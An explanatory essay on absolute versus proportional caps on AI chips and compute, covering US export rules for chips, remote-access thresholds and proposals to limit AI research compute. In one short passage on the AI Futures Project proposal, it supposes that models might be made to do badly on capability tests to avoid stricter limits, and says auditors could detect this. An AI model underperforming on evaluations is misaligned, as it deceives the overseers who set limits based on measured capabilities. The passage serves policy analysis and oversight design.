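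BIS announced its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, a week before President Biden left office. The rule set no national limit for 18 close allies. BIS would presume refusal for exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country got the same absolute cap. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would presume approval until a country had received 790 million TPP between 2025 and 2027, and refusal after that. The cap equals 49,900 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each.

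A government could double its cap from about 50,000 chips to about 100,000 by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Small orders did not count towards the cap. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) puts the limit for this exception at 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 1,700 H100s. The limit applied to each buyer each year, so 30 buyers in one country could together import 51,000 chips, slightly more than the standard national cap. Companies would therefore have had a reason to present themselves as several buyers if they could.

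Large companies could also apply for approved status, and their chips counted separately from the national allocations, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A company headquartered in the United States or a close ally could become a "universal" approved user and build data centres in many countries without a licence for each shipment. These companies' limits were percentages of their own worldwide AI computing power. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives a limit of 7% for any single country outside the close allies. The limit for all such countries combined was 25%, and American companies had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States.

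An American company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could place up to 70,000 in Malaysia, for example, and up to 250,000 across all countries outside the close allies. It would need at least four countries to reach 250,000, because three at 7% each could hold only 210,000. At least 500,000 would have to stay in the United States.

The 7% limit equals the national cap of 50,000 when a company owns about 714,000 H100-equivalents. Above that size, one approved company could install more in a country than all the buyers who needed ordinary licences combined. If a company with a million H100-equivalents grew 2.6-fold, its limit in each country would rise from 70,000 to 182,000, while the national cap would stay at 50,000.

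A company can defeat a proportional cap by padding its total, but getting companies to build up their totals was a large part of the Diffusion Rule's purpose. To add 7,000 chips in one country, a company already at its limits had to add 100,000 worldwide, with 75,000 of them in the United States or a close ally. The worry behind this, as Harithas (2025) explains in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, was that data centres go where power is cheap, infrastructure is easy to build and governments offer incentives, and those places may not be reliable partners for the United States. The percentages would have kept most of each company's computing power in trusted countries however large the company became.

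### How 50,000 chips would have aged

BIS set the national cap in TPP, so as chips improved, the cap would have allowed fewer of them, but the total computing power allowed would have stayed the same. Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor, has a TPP of about 36,000, so the same allocation would have covered about 22,000 B200s.

The allocation's share of world capacity would have fallen faster.

| January | World stock (H100-equivalents) | National cap as a share |
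|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 million | 1% |
| 2026 | 15 million | 0.33% |
| 2027 | 39 million | 0.13% |
| 2028 | 101 million | 0.05% |

*The 2025 and 2026 figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates. Later ones assume growth of 2.6 times a year.*

A country would have needed about a million H100-equivalents (16 billion TPP) to hold 1% of the world's stock in January 2028, or 20 times its allocation. Doubling the cap by signing an agreement would have offset about nine months of growth in the world's stock.

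Whether this decline was a flaw depends on the cap's purpose. BIS described the rule as a way to reduce the risks from the uncontrolled spread of the most advanced models and the largest clusters. An absolute cap suits that aim, but this one was generous at first. Fifty thousand H100s running for a year at 40% of their peak would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

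The White House said the national cap was also meant to ensure that American technology could serve foreign governments, healthcare providers and local businesses. Their need for computing power will probably grow as they use AI more. A cap that allowed more than enough computing power for a country's hospitals and banks in 2025 could therefore have started to constrain them by 2027, even if nobody there wanted to train a large model.

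ArentFox Schiff points out that the allocation was also the same everywhere, regardless of a country's size. India would have had one H100 for every 29,000 people and Malta one for every 11. Equal caps make sense for limiting the largest cluster anyone could build, because a cluster in Malta can train the same model as one in India, but they make very little sense as a way to supply local businesses.

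BIS did not include a formula for raising the allocations. It said the three-year plan would make the rule predictable for industry, but declined to set amounts for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing. A company planning a data centre to open in 2028 would have had to guess that year's allocation. A schedule of rising caps would have helped such companies plan, but it would have committed BIS to allowing more chips before it knew what they could do.

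Industry executives told MeriTalk and other outlets that the rule would derail progress in AI and stifle American innovation. The Trump administration largely agreed. In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS objected to the rule's burden on companies and its damage to relations with dozens of countries it had put in a second tier.

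The formal repeal came 18 months later, in a rule on remote computing that took effect on November 19, 2026. That rule describes the Diffusion Rule as never having been enforced. The arithmetic above therefore shows what the caps would have allowed, but there is no record of how buyers, governments or smugglers would have responded.

### Half of what Americans bought

The Trump administration's rule for chip sales to China uses a percentage. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. It covers Nvidia's H200 (a version of the H100 with more and faster memory) and other chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS previously presumed it would refuse to license these chips for China. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

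One condition limits the total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau to 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment to the application date.

Since every H200 has the same TPP, half the TPP is also half the number of chips. If American customers have bought U chips, Chinese customers can buy up to 0.5U, which is one third of the two countries' combined total of 1.5U. The 50% limit applies only to American purchases, so China cannot raise its limit by buying more. If the 50% limit had applied to the two countries' combined purchases, China could have bought as many chips as the United States.

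Each product has its own limit, so a chip designed only for China would have a limit of zero. That rules out the approach Nvidia took with the A800 and H800.

A cumulative total can only go up. In the following example, American customers buy fewer chips each year as newer models come out.

| Year | American purchases that year | American total so far | Limit on China's total | Limit for that year if based on annual sales |
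|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 1,600,000 | 800,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 1,700,000 | 850,000 | 50,000 |

If Chinese buyers bought nothing until the third year, they could buy 850,000 chips that year, while Americans bought 100,000. A limit based on annual sales would allow them 50,000. The H200 was at about this stage when its export rule was introduced, because American buyers had moved on to better chips in early 2025.

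The 50% cap on H200s stops changing once American purchases stop. In practice, it is now close to an absolute cap whose size depends on past sales.

The total also depends on information from exporters, who can sell more to China if the American figure is higher. The rule requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips' performance, but the laboratory doesn't count shipments. BIS says it will routinely check the exporters' evidence. A manufacturer should know how many chips it shipped to American customers, but it may not know how many those customers later moved to data centres abroad. Server makers that also export H200s may have little idea how many their competitors have sent to China.

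### Estimates for the H200

The day after the rule took effect, Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) that it would allow exports of up to 850,000 H200s.

1. Nvidia had sold 4.3 million chips of the H100 and H200 generation by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Because the H200 only became available in the second quarter of 2024, Egan and Sanders attribute 2 million of these to it.
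2. They assume that 85% went to American customers, or 1.7 million. This comes from a survey of AI supercomputers in early 2025, which found 74.4% of the world's computing power in the United States and 11.5% in other countries besides China.
3. Half of 1.7 million is 850,000.

AMD's MI325X, the other chip most likely to get licences, brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. If BIS licensed every chip eligible under the rule, including the H100, the total could reach 2.3 million.

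Both assumptions are rough. If Americans bought 70% of the H200s instead of 85%, the limit would be 700,000. The 85% figure is a share of all the computing power in a sample of large clusters, which may differ from the share of H200 sales. Chips that American companies run in Europe or Asia do not count towards the total.

The figure of 850,000 H200s is an estimated ceiling and does not show how many Nvidia has shipped to China. Each sale also requires a licence, a willing buyer and permission to bring the chips into China. When CNAS published its analysis, Chinese customs officers had reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, while officials were telling technology companies to buy them only if necessary.

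According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. That is more than CNAS's ceiling for China itself, although buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need. The 50% limit would not have applied to these chips, because it covers only exports to China and Macau. By default, BIS still refuses to allow H200s for Chinese-owned sites in other countries.

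### Does the percentage protect the American lead?

BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding America's capabilities or supply, and to keep exports from using factory capacity needed for American orders. The 50% limit is only loosely connected to either aim.

The limit compares purchases of only one chip, but the American lead depends on all AI chips. American companies have been buying newer chips in large numbers, so the maximum of 850,000 H200s alone would give China far less than a third of the two countries' combined computing power. But the limit also ignores the chips China makes, rents and smuggles. Egan and Sanders estimate that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so selling the maximum would have more than tripled China's new supply that year.

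A cap set as a percentage of past sales also doesn't prevent H200s for China from using factory capacity that could have made better chips for American customers. BIS requires exporters to certify that this won't happen, but Egan and Sanders doubt that anyone could credibly do so. The H200 uses the same manufacturing process and advanced packaging as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and SK Hynix, the main supplier of high-bandwidth memory, had already sold its entire 2026 output.

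They also consider most of the other safeguards unenforceable. For example, the rule bars military users from using the chips, including over the internet, but relies on Chinese cloud companies to report their own customers. BIS can also approve exports above 50% whenever it likes, so the limit is more a statement of current policy than a constraint.

Supporters of the sales can point out that a ceiling on an old chip matters less every year. Egan and Sanders concede that if American computing power keeps tripling annually while exports stay fixed, the American lead will widen. They worry more that the administration will apply the same formula to Blackwell. If American customers had bought 3 million B200s, China could buy 1.5 million, with about four times the computing power of the 850,000 H200s, and that limit would keep rising with American sales. The same 50% cap is therefore much looser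 for a product near the start of its life than for one near the end.

### The threshold for renting to Chinese companies

Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips can rent them abroad. The October 2023 controls barred exporting chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it was unclear whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) recounts how data centres serving Chinese customers then grew quickly in South-East Asia.

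In November 2026, BIS responded with an absolute threshold. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts this at more than 12 million TPP, in one data centre or several that share computing resources or workloads. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

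Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s or H200s, or 333 B200s. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts renting out more than this on chips it already has.

The official text makes the rule effective on publication, scheduled for November 19, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS published it that day. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Some press reports mistook this deadline for the start date of the whole rule.

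BIS wants to prevent Chinese companies from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced models that could help with weapons, spying or cyberattacks. An absolute threshold fits this purpose, and BIS set it low. If 760 H100s ran at 40% of their peak for a year, they would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4% of the estimate for Grok 4.

A Chinese company could still rent 7,500 H100s by taking 750 from each of ten unconnected data centres. Training one model across them would be difficult, and the sites might then count as linked because they shared a workload. Running a finished model is easier to split, since each site can run its own copy and answer its own users' requests. The threshold therefore probably works better against training models than against running them for customers.

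The limit also depends on how BIS counts the customers at one site. If the threshold applies to each company, a data centre could rent 750 H100s to each of 20 Chinese companies without a licence. If it applies to all of them together, the limit is 760 H100s for the whole group. Summaries of the rule use both the singular and the plural, so they don't settle which reading is correct.

These details hardly matter for the largest sites. ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents added between January and October 2026 at sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia. Three sites in Johor have about 94% of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. BIS could have set the threshold ten times higher and still covered all three.

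BIS will decide those sites' applications case by case and has not said which factors it will consider. The rule also exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. Chris McGuire, quoted by ChinaTalk, warned that this exemption could become a very large loophole. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS accepts a broad definition of recommending videos, much of that business could continue.

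The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. For now, a Chinese company could rent H200s in Virginia. Those chips might count as American purchases under the January rule, in which case every two of them would raise the limit on exports to China by one chip.

ChinaTalk, which calls the measure a landmark, estimates its effect by the end of 2028. Each additional 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule blocks would delay the computing power available for China's most advanced models by slightly more than a month. Blocking half would delay it by more than five months. The estimate covers computing power, not the quality of Chinese models, which may lag by less because developers can copy ideas or steal finished models.

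BIS argues that companies should not be able to get around chip controls by renting the same chips abroad. Critics question whether it has the power to stop them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export regulations, and had asked Congress for a law extending its authority. According to National Law Review, BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited these rentals. That reading would expose data centres to penalties for business they thought was legal.

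The rule separately requires exporters to get a licence for any advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, this requirement sets no national allocation. A country's supply now depends on BIS's decisions on individual licences, which lets BIS respond to new evidence of smuggling but gives buyers no fixed quantity to plan around.

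### Nvidia's reported limit of 49%

Nvidia may have set a proportional limit of its own. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November 2026 the company told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, which would cap Chinese customers' share at 49%. The article quotes no contract or statement from Nvidia, so both the limit and its terms remain unconfirmed. It also doesn't specify whether "business" means revenue, chips or hours of use.

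If Nvidia's 49% limit applies to chips, an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers, about 65 times the federal threshold of 760. An operator with 1,000 could rent them only 490, which is below the threshold. The two limits are equal for an operator with about 1,550 H100s (760 / 0.49). Nvidia's limit is stricter below that size and the federal one is stricter above it, assuming that BIS adds all Chinese customers together.

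If the limit applies to revenue, prices would also matter. An operator that charged its Chinese customers half price could rent them about 66% of its chips while getting only 49% of its revenue from them. It could also rent more to them and stay within the limit by finding more customers from other countries.

A 49% limit could make operators less dependent on Chinese customers, but it would do little to stop a Chinese developer from renting enough chips at a large site to train an advanced model. For sites like those in Johor, the limit would matter mainly if BIS granted licences to exceed the federal threshold. Nvidia's percentage would then be the only numerical limit, unless BIS wrote another into the licence.

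## Should a cap on AI research compute be proportional or absolute?

Export rules limit who can buy or rent chips. Some researchers want the US government to also limit how American developers use the chips they already have. They would cap AI R&D compute, the computing power a developer uses for experiments, for training, and for running AI systems to build better AI. They worry that once AI systems do most of this research, capabilities will improve too fast for anyone to check that the new systems are safe.

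In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The letter did not specify a method. Two proposals published that summer would pace research by limiting compute, one with percentages and the other with a fixed amount.

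### A percentage of each developer's compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposal would require each leading developer to use at least 70% of its compute for external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, and at least 25% for safety research that the developer publishes. That leaves at most 5% for improving capabilities, including training new models. A developer with 100,000 chips could use up to 5,000 for this.

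The two minimums require developers to put the compute they can no longer use for new models into serving customers and safety research. Serving customers brings in revenue, which makes the limit easier to accept. Some safety research needs a lot of compute, for example to monitor AI systems while they work.

The percentages also tie research to sales, because a developer can use only one chip for capabilities for every 14 that serve customers. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips but customers for only 56,000 of them. If idle chips don't count towards the total, it can use only 80,000 chips, including 4,000 for capabilities, and must leave the other 20,000 idle. It would have a reason to cut its prices to increase demand.

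A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since many projects combine the two. The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check that developers publish the results and code from their safety research, apart from approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A developer that used its safety compute to improve its own models would then have to share the benefit with every competitor. But if the rules required too much openness, developers would keep their best code out of safety experiments, making those experiments less useful. The project suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if all of it went to capabilities, and raising it to 25% once the rules work. Even then, the project assumes in its forecasts that published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another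 5% of compute, so the effective limit on capabilities research is closer to 10%.

The auditors would have access similar to an employee's and would check that external inference really served customers. Otherwise a developer could pay another company to generate training data with the developer's models and send it back, so developers would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

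The government would also measure capabilities and change the percentages if progress was too fast or too slow. It could use a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Developers might deliberately make their models do badly on the tests to avoid stricter limits, but according to the project, auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks. In an emergency, the government could raise the inference minimum to 100%, which would stop the training of new models. The capabilities limit would then be zero, and a cap of zero is the same whether it is proportional or absolute.

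Kokotajlo's group calls these ideas tentative and says it spent less than a week on them. It also criticizes its own percentages on the grounds that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time at low capability levels.

Suppose a developer working at full speed would need 12 months to reach the next level of capability, 6 months for the level after that and 3 months for the third, because each new system speeds up the research. A cap that halves the speed throughout would add 12, 6 and 3 months to these stages. More than half of the extra time would come in the first stage, when the systems are least dangerous and least able to help with safety research. To add 12 months to the last stage, the cap would have to cut the speed there to a fifth of full speed.

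The group would therefore prefer a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each developer's work, and the government might require it to stay below, say, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This could stop a particular dangerous model while still allowing fast progress when it was safe. But it depends on assessors who can estimate such risks accurately and resist pressure from the companies. No such institution exists yet, and compute is much easier to measure than risk.

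### A fixed amount for each company

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026) proposes an absolute cap on the R&D compute each company may use in a year. He is unsure whether slowing down will ever be desirable, but wants governments to have a workable method ready in case it is.

His proposal has three layers:

1. A hard cap limits each company's total R&D compute for the year, counted in FLOP.
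2. Below the cap, a tax rises with the amount of R&D compute. It starts high enough to spare small companies.
3. A separate cap limits the size of any single training run.

The third layer stops a company from using its whole yearly allowance on one model. The only estimate Calero cites, which covers one company in one year, is that final training runs use about 10% of R&D compute. If that share is typical, a company allowed 10^27 FLOP a year would normally train its main model with about 10^26 FLOP. Without the third layer, it could use ten times as much.

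Calero uses both a cap and a tax because they suit different harms. A hard limit is safer if danger jumps at some level of capability, whereas a tax suits harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption. A tax also lets the most valuable research continue. As algorithms improve, companies will be willing to pay more for research compute, so they will move closer to the cap. This relieves some of the pressure on the rule, but it also means the tax restrains them less.

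Calero notes that under an absolute cap, a company could split in two to claim two caps, so regulators would have to add up the compute of related companies. A company gains nothing by splitting under a percentage cap, as under pro rata division.

Misreported use threatens both kinds of cap. Calero suggests checking a company's reported R&D by subtracting its inference from the total compute it owns, but he notes that a dishonest company could label research as inference. It could gain a lot from a little mislabeling. If a developer with 100,000 chips reports 95,000 as inference, it appears to use only 5,000 for research. If 5% of the "inference" chips are secretly used for research, the real number is nearly 10,000. The cap on single training runs helps because a very large run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments.

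Some work is also hard to classify. A developer might use a finished model to write training data, which looks like inference but serves research. Calero would count any compute the developer controls or pays for if the results help its R&D.

### Progress stored up during a slowdown

Chips and algorithms keep improving while a limit is in force, so lifting it can cause a burst of progress. Calero calls this stored progress an overhang and uses it to argue against short pauses. Suppose a developer's computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year. After a six-month pause in training, the developer could train a model with the equivalent of 2.8 times as much compute as before, and after a two-year pause, about 60 times as much. A pause that ends too early might therefore delay the dangerous period without lengthening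 it, and could even shorten it.

A large overhang also makes a limit harder to enforce, because breaking it becomes cheaper and more rewarding, and more companies and countries can do it. Calero therefore prefers limits that rise slowly and last through the dangerous period. He adds that a cap on R&D compute would slow algorithmic progress, and that a slowdown of several years would probably slow hardware progress too by reducing demand for chips.

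The type of cap greatly affects how much is stored. The table shows a developer that starts with 100,000 chips and triples its total every year.

| Year | Total chips | 5% limit | Fixed limit of 5,000 as a share | Possible jump in research compute if the fixed limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 20-fold |
| 1 | 300,000 | 15,000 | 1.7% | 60-fold |
| 2 | 900,000 | 45,000 | 0.56% | 180-fold |
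| 3 | 2,700,000 | 135,000 | 0.19% | 540-fold |

Under the 5% limit, the possible jump is always 20-fold, but the amount of research compute allowed grows with the total. That amount equals the developer's entire original fleet once the total has grown 20-fold, which takes about 2.7 years if the total triples every year and 4.3 years if it doubles. Research compute returns to its earlier level even sooner if the developer was previously using only part of its fleet for research. If it was using half, a 5% limit cuts its research compute to a tenth, and tripling the total every year restores the old amount after 2.1 years.

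That is a serious problem for a rule meant to slow progress. The AI Futures Project can answer that the percentages are adjustable, but to hold research at 5,000 chips in this example, the government would have to cut the limit from 5% to 1.7% after one year and 0.56% after two. A fixed cap automatically becomes a smaller share of the total as capacity grows, which also puts more of the slowdown in the later stages, where the AI Futures Project wants it. The drawback is that research compute would jump much more than under a proportional cap if the cap were suddenly lifted.

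### Large and small developers

Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips and another has 25,000. A 5% cap allows them 5,000 and 1,250 chips for research, which preserves the larger developer's four-to-one advantage. An absolute cap of 3,000 chips each makes them equal if both would otherwise use more. Total research compute is about the same under both rules, at 6,250 and 6,000 chips.

The equal limit removes one reason to race, because developers can no longer do more research by buying more chips. But it also removes the leader's margin over its rivals. A developer with a clear lead can delay a model for safety testing and stay ahead, but may be less willing to delay if a rival is about to catch up. Calero warns that caps on individual companies would bind only the leaders and let more followers catch up, which would make some risks worse. For instance, if four companies have similar models,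 a thief has more places to steal one from.

A percentage cap can be much harsher than an absolute cap for a small company. A start-up with 3,000 chips could use all of them for research under the absolute cap but only 150 under a 5% cap. If it had no product to sell yet, it could not meet a 70% minimum for external inference. The AI Futures Project applies its percentages only to leading developers, so a regulator would have to decide when a growing start-up became one. The start-up might then have to cut its research compute by 95% immediately. An absolute cap needs no such boundary because a company too small to reach the limit can ignore it.

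Unlike a fixed cap, a percentage cap also rewards a developer for padding its total with cheap chips. If the purpose is to slow research, there is little reason to allow a company more research compute because its sales or chip purchases have grown, so the condition for preferring a proportional cap will usually not be met. The main argument for a percentage here is that large companies would find it easier to accept.

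### Fixed limits in proposed treaties

Treaty proposals mostly use absolute limits. The most detailed is a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary.

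| Limit | What the draft agreement requires |
|---|---|
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one cluster | Keep the chips in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |
| Training with more than 10^22 FLOP | Report the run and get approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |

The limits on uninspected cluster size and training compute support one another. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at 40% of their peak speed at 16-bit precision, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a group that kept its cluster small enough to avoid inspection would find illegal training impractically slow. The training limit is severe, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about 500 times that much compute.

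Scher and colleagues choose absolute limits because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, whatever their share of the world's stock. But a fixed limit gives less protection as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Their draft therefore also bans research into better training methods, a restriction they regard as regrettable but necessary.

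The limits can also change. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could change a limit immediately for 30 days, but keeping the change longer would require approval from both the United States and China. Either country could block a revision, as the states on the Colorado River can, and the old limit would then become weaker as algorithms improved.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest a method for deciding when to revise a limit. They too prefer limits in FLOP, because these can be defined precisely and applied before training starts, while tests of a finished model may miss unknown dangers. A panel of experts would meet regularly and lower the limit when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. If the new model needed only a third as much, for example, a limit of 10^24 FLOP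 might fall to about 3.3 × 10^23. They admit that someone still has to choose the performance tests, and that the limit would need a large safety margin until such tests improve.

### Fixed and relative thresholds for training runs

Existing laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight, a milder measure than a cap. The EU's AI Act puts additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule used a threshold of 10^26. A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run so far, such as at a tenth of its size.

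*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models each kind of cap would cover. It projects total AI compute, with median growth of about 4.1 times a year, and assumes that 30–40% of it will go to training released models. It then divides this training compute among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023.

| Year | New models above 10^25 FLOP | New models above 10^26 FLOP | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
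|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| 2027 | 40 | 23 | 16 |
| 2028 | 48 | 34 | 15 |

*Median forecasts. The yearly figures for the fixed thresholds are differences between cumulative medians.*

By the end of 2028, a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover 165 models in total (90% range: 103 to 306), and one of 10^26 FLOP would cover 81 (45 to 148). The median number of new models covered by the relative threshold stays about the same every year, which would make a regulator's workload easier to plan. But the range for 2028 alone is 7 to 35 models.

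These forecasts used data from before most of the growth they predict, and Kumar and Manning warn that their database leaves out some less prominent models. This bias is probably small for the largest models. When they applied their method to 2020–2023, all the actual numbers fell within its 90% ranges, but this is a weak test because they had fitted the method to the same years.

A manageable workload is a good reason for a relative threshold only if a model's danger depends on how its training compute compares with the largest model's. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run so far, and that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold is then 5 × 10^25, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is covered. If someone then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 10^26 is exempt although it could be just as useful to a terrorist as the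 earlier one. For harms like this, a fixed threshold is better, and the regulator needs more staff. A relative threshold makes more sense when the worry is that one developer will get far ahead of the others.

A relative limit would also work badly as a ban. If the rule barred anyone from training a model with more than twice the compute of the largest so far, each run at the limit would double the limit for the next. Four such runs in a year could raise it 16-fold.

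### Would developers and the public lose too much?

The most direct objection to any of these caps is that slower AI research delays its benefits. IFP lists these benefits as faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, and says slowing down should not be decided lightly. Kokotajlo answered a similar charge in July by telling Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" but that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth. Semafor's writer thought existing models could support years of innovation even if research on better ones stopped.

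The strength of that reply depends on what happens to the freed compute. Under the 70% minimum, most of it would serve customers, so people would get more use out of existing models while they waited longer for better ones. A fixed cap on R&D doesn't require companies to use the freed compute this way, but they would have a commercial reason to. The 25% for safety research is a larger sacrifice, because it earns nothing directly. A cure that only a more capable model could find would still come later under any of these rules. Scher and colleagues openly accept this delay, but allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

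IFP proposes that the government work out in advance which kinds of automated research would be dangerous, then encourage companies to move compute and staff from those to inference, safety research or protection against misuse once they cross a threshold. It does not think the evidence justifies doing this yet. In August 2026, Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration in capabilities, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its newest models were on a faster trend. IFP also warns against waiting for a crisis, when frightened politicians might ban data centres altogether and lose the benefits of existing models too.

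### Would China take the lead?

The large American advantage in compute weakens the objection that American limits would hand the lead to China, though the objection still has some force. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13–14 months behind if their developers could not learn from American work. Chinese developers learn from it partly by distillation, which means training on the outputs of a better model, so they would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

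ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each improvement in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If each step takes four times as much, a developer that gives up three quarters of its compute falls back only one step.

A 5% limit is a much deeper cut than that. Suppose Chinese developers have 1 unit of compute and American developers have 16, and both spend half of it on R&D. The Americans use 8 units for research and the Chinese use 0.5. Limiting the Americans to 5% of their compute would leave them 0.8 units for research, shrinking their advantage from 16-fold to 1.6-fold. Published safety research could shrink that advantage further, because Chinese developers can read the research too.

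If both countries' compute triples every year, the 5% limit preserves the Americans' 1.6-fold advantage in research compute, but a cap fixed at 0.8 units would let the Chinese developers overtake them after about five months. The Chinese developers would not immediately have better models, since the Americans would start with better models and algorithms, but an American government could not leave the cap at that level for long. So a country acting alone has a good reason to prefer a percentage cap, or at least an absolute cap that rises on a schedule.

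The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It argues that this leaves time for a temporary slowdown, and that the government could relax the limits if China came close. It also thinks poor security undermines the case for racing, because China could steal a more powerful model soon after an American company built it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral American pause might gain only about six months, so they want a treaty.

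Under the proposed treaty, the two countries would face the same fixed limits, and the United States would give up its lead, as the larger developer does in the earlier example. Equal limits may help persuade China to join, but they will be harder to defend in Washington. A cap set as a percentage of each country's compute would look fairer there, but it would require China to accept permanent inferiority.

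### Could a government misuse the power?

Any of these rules would give officials power over a valuable industry. IFP says new policies should avoid creating a regulator that is likely to misuse its power, for example by concentrating control of AI in a few companies. The AI Futures Project argues that compute limits are harder to misuse than its preferred system of risk assessments. A government that wanted to punish one company could pressure an assessor to call it dangerous, and nobody could prove that the judgment was biased. If every developer is capped at the same percentage, auditors would have to ignore a measurable violation to favour one.

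That argument holds for a fixed rule but is weaker when officials can change the percentages, because they can time the changes to suit a favoured company. They can also use a uniform number to target a particular company. In the example of the two developers, an absolute cap of 20,000 chips could affect only the larger one, and a minimum for external inference would hurt a start-up with few customers more than an established cloud business. Calero would also let companies raise their caps by presenting an approved safety case, which rewards good safety work but brings back the discretion that a numerical limit was meant to remove.

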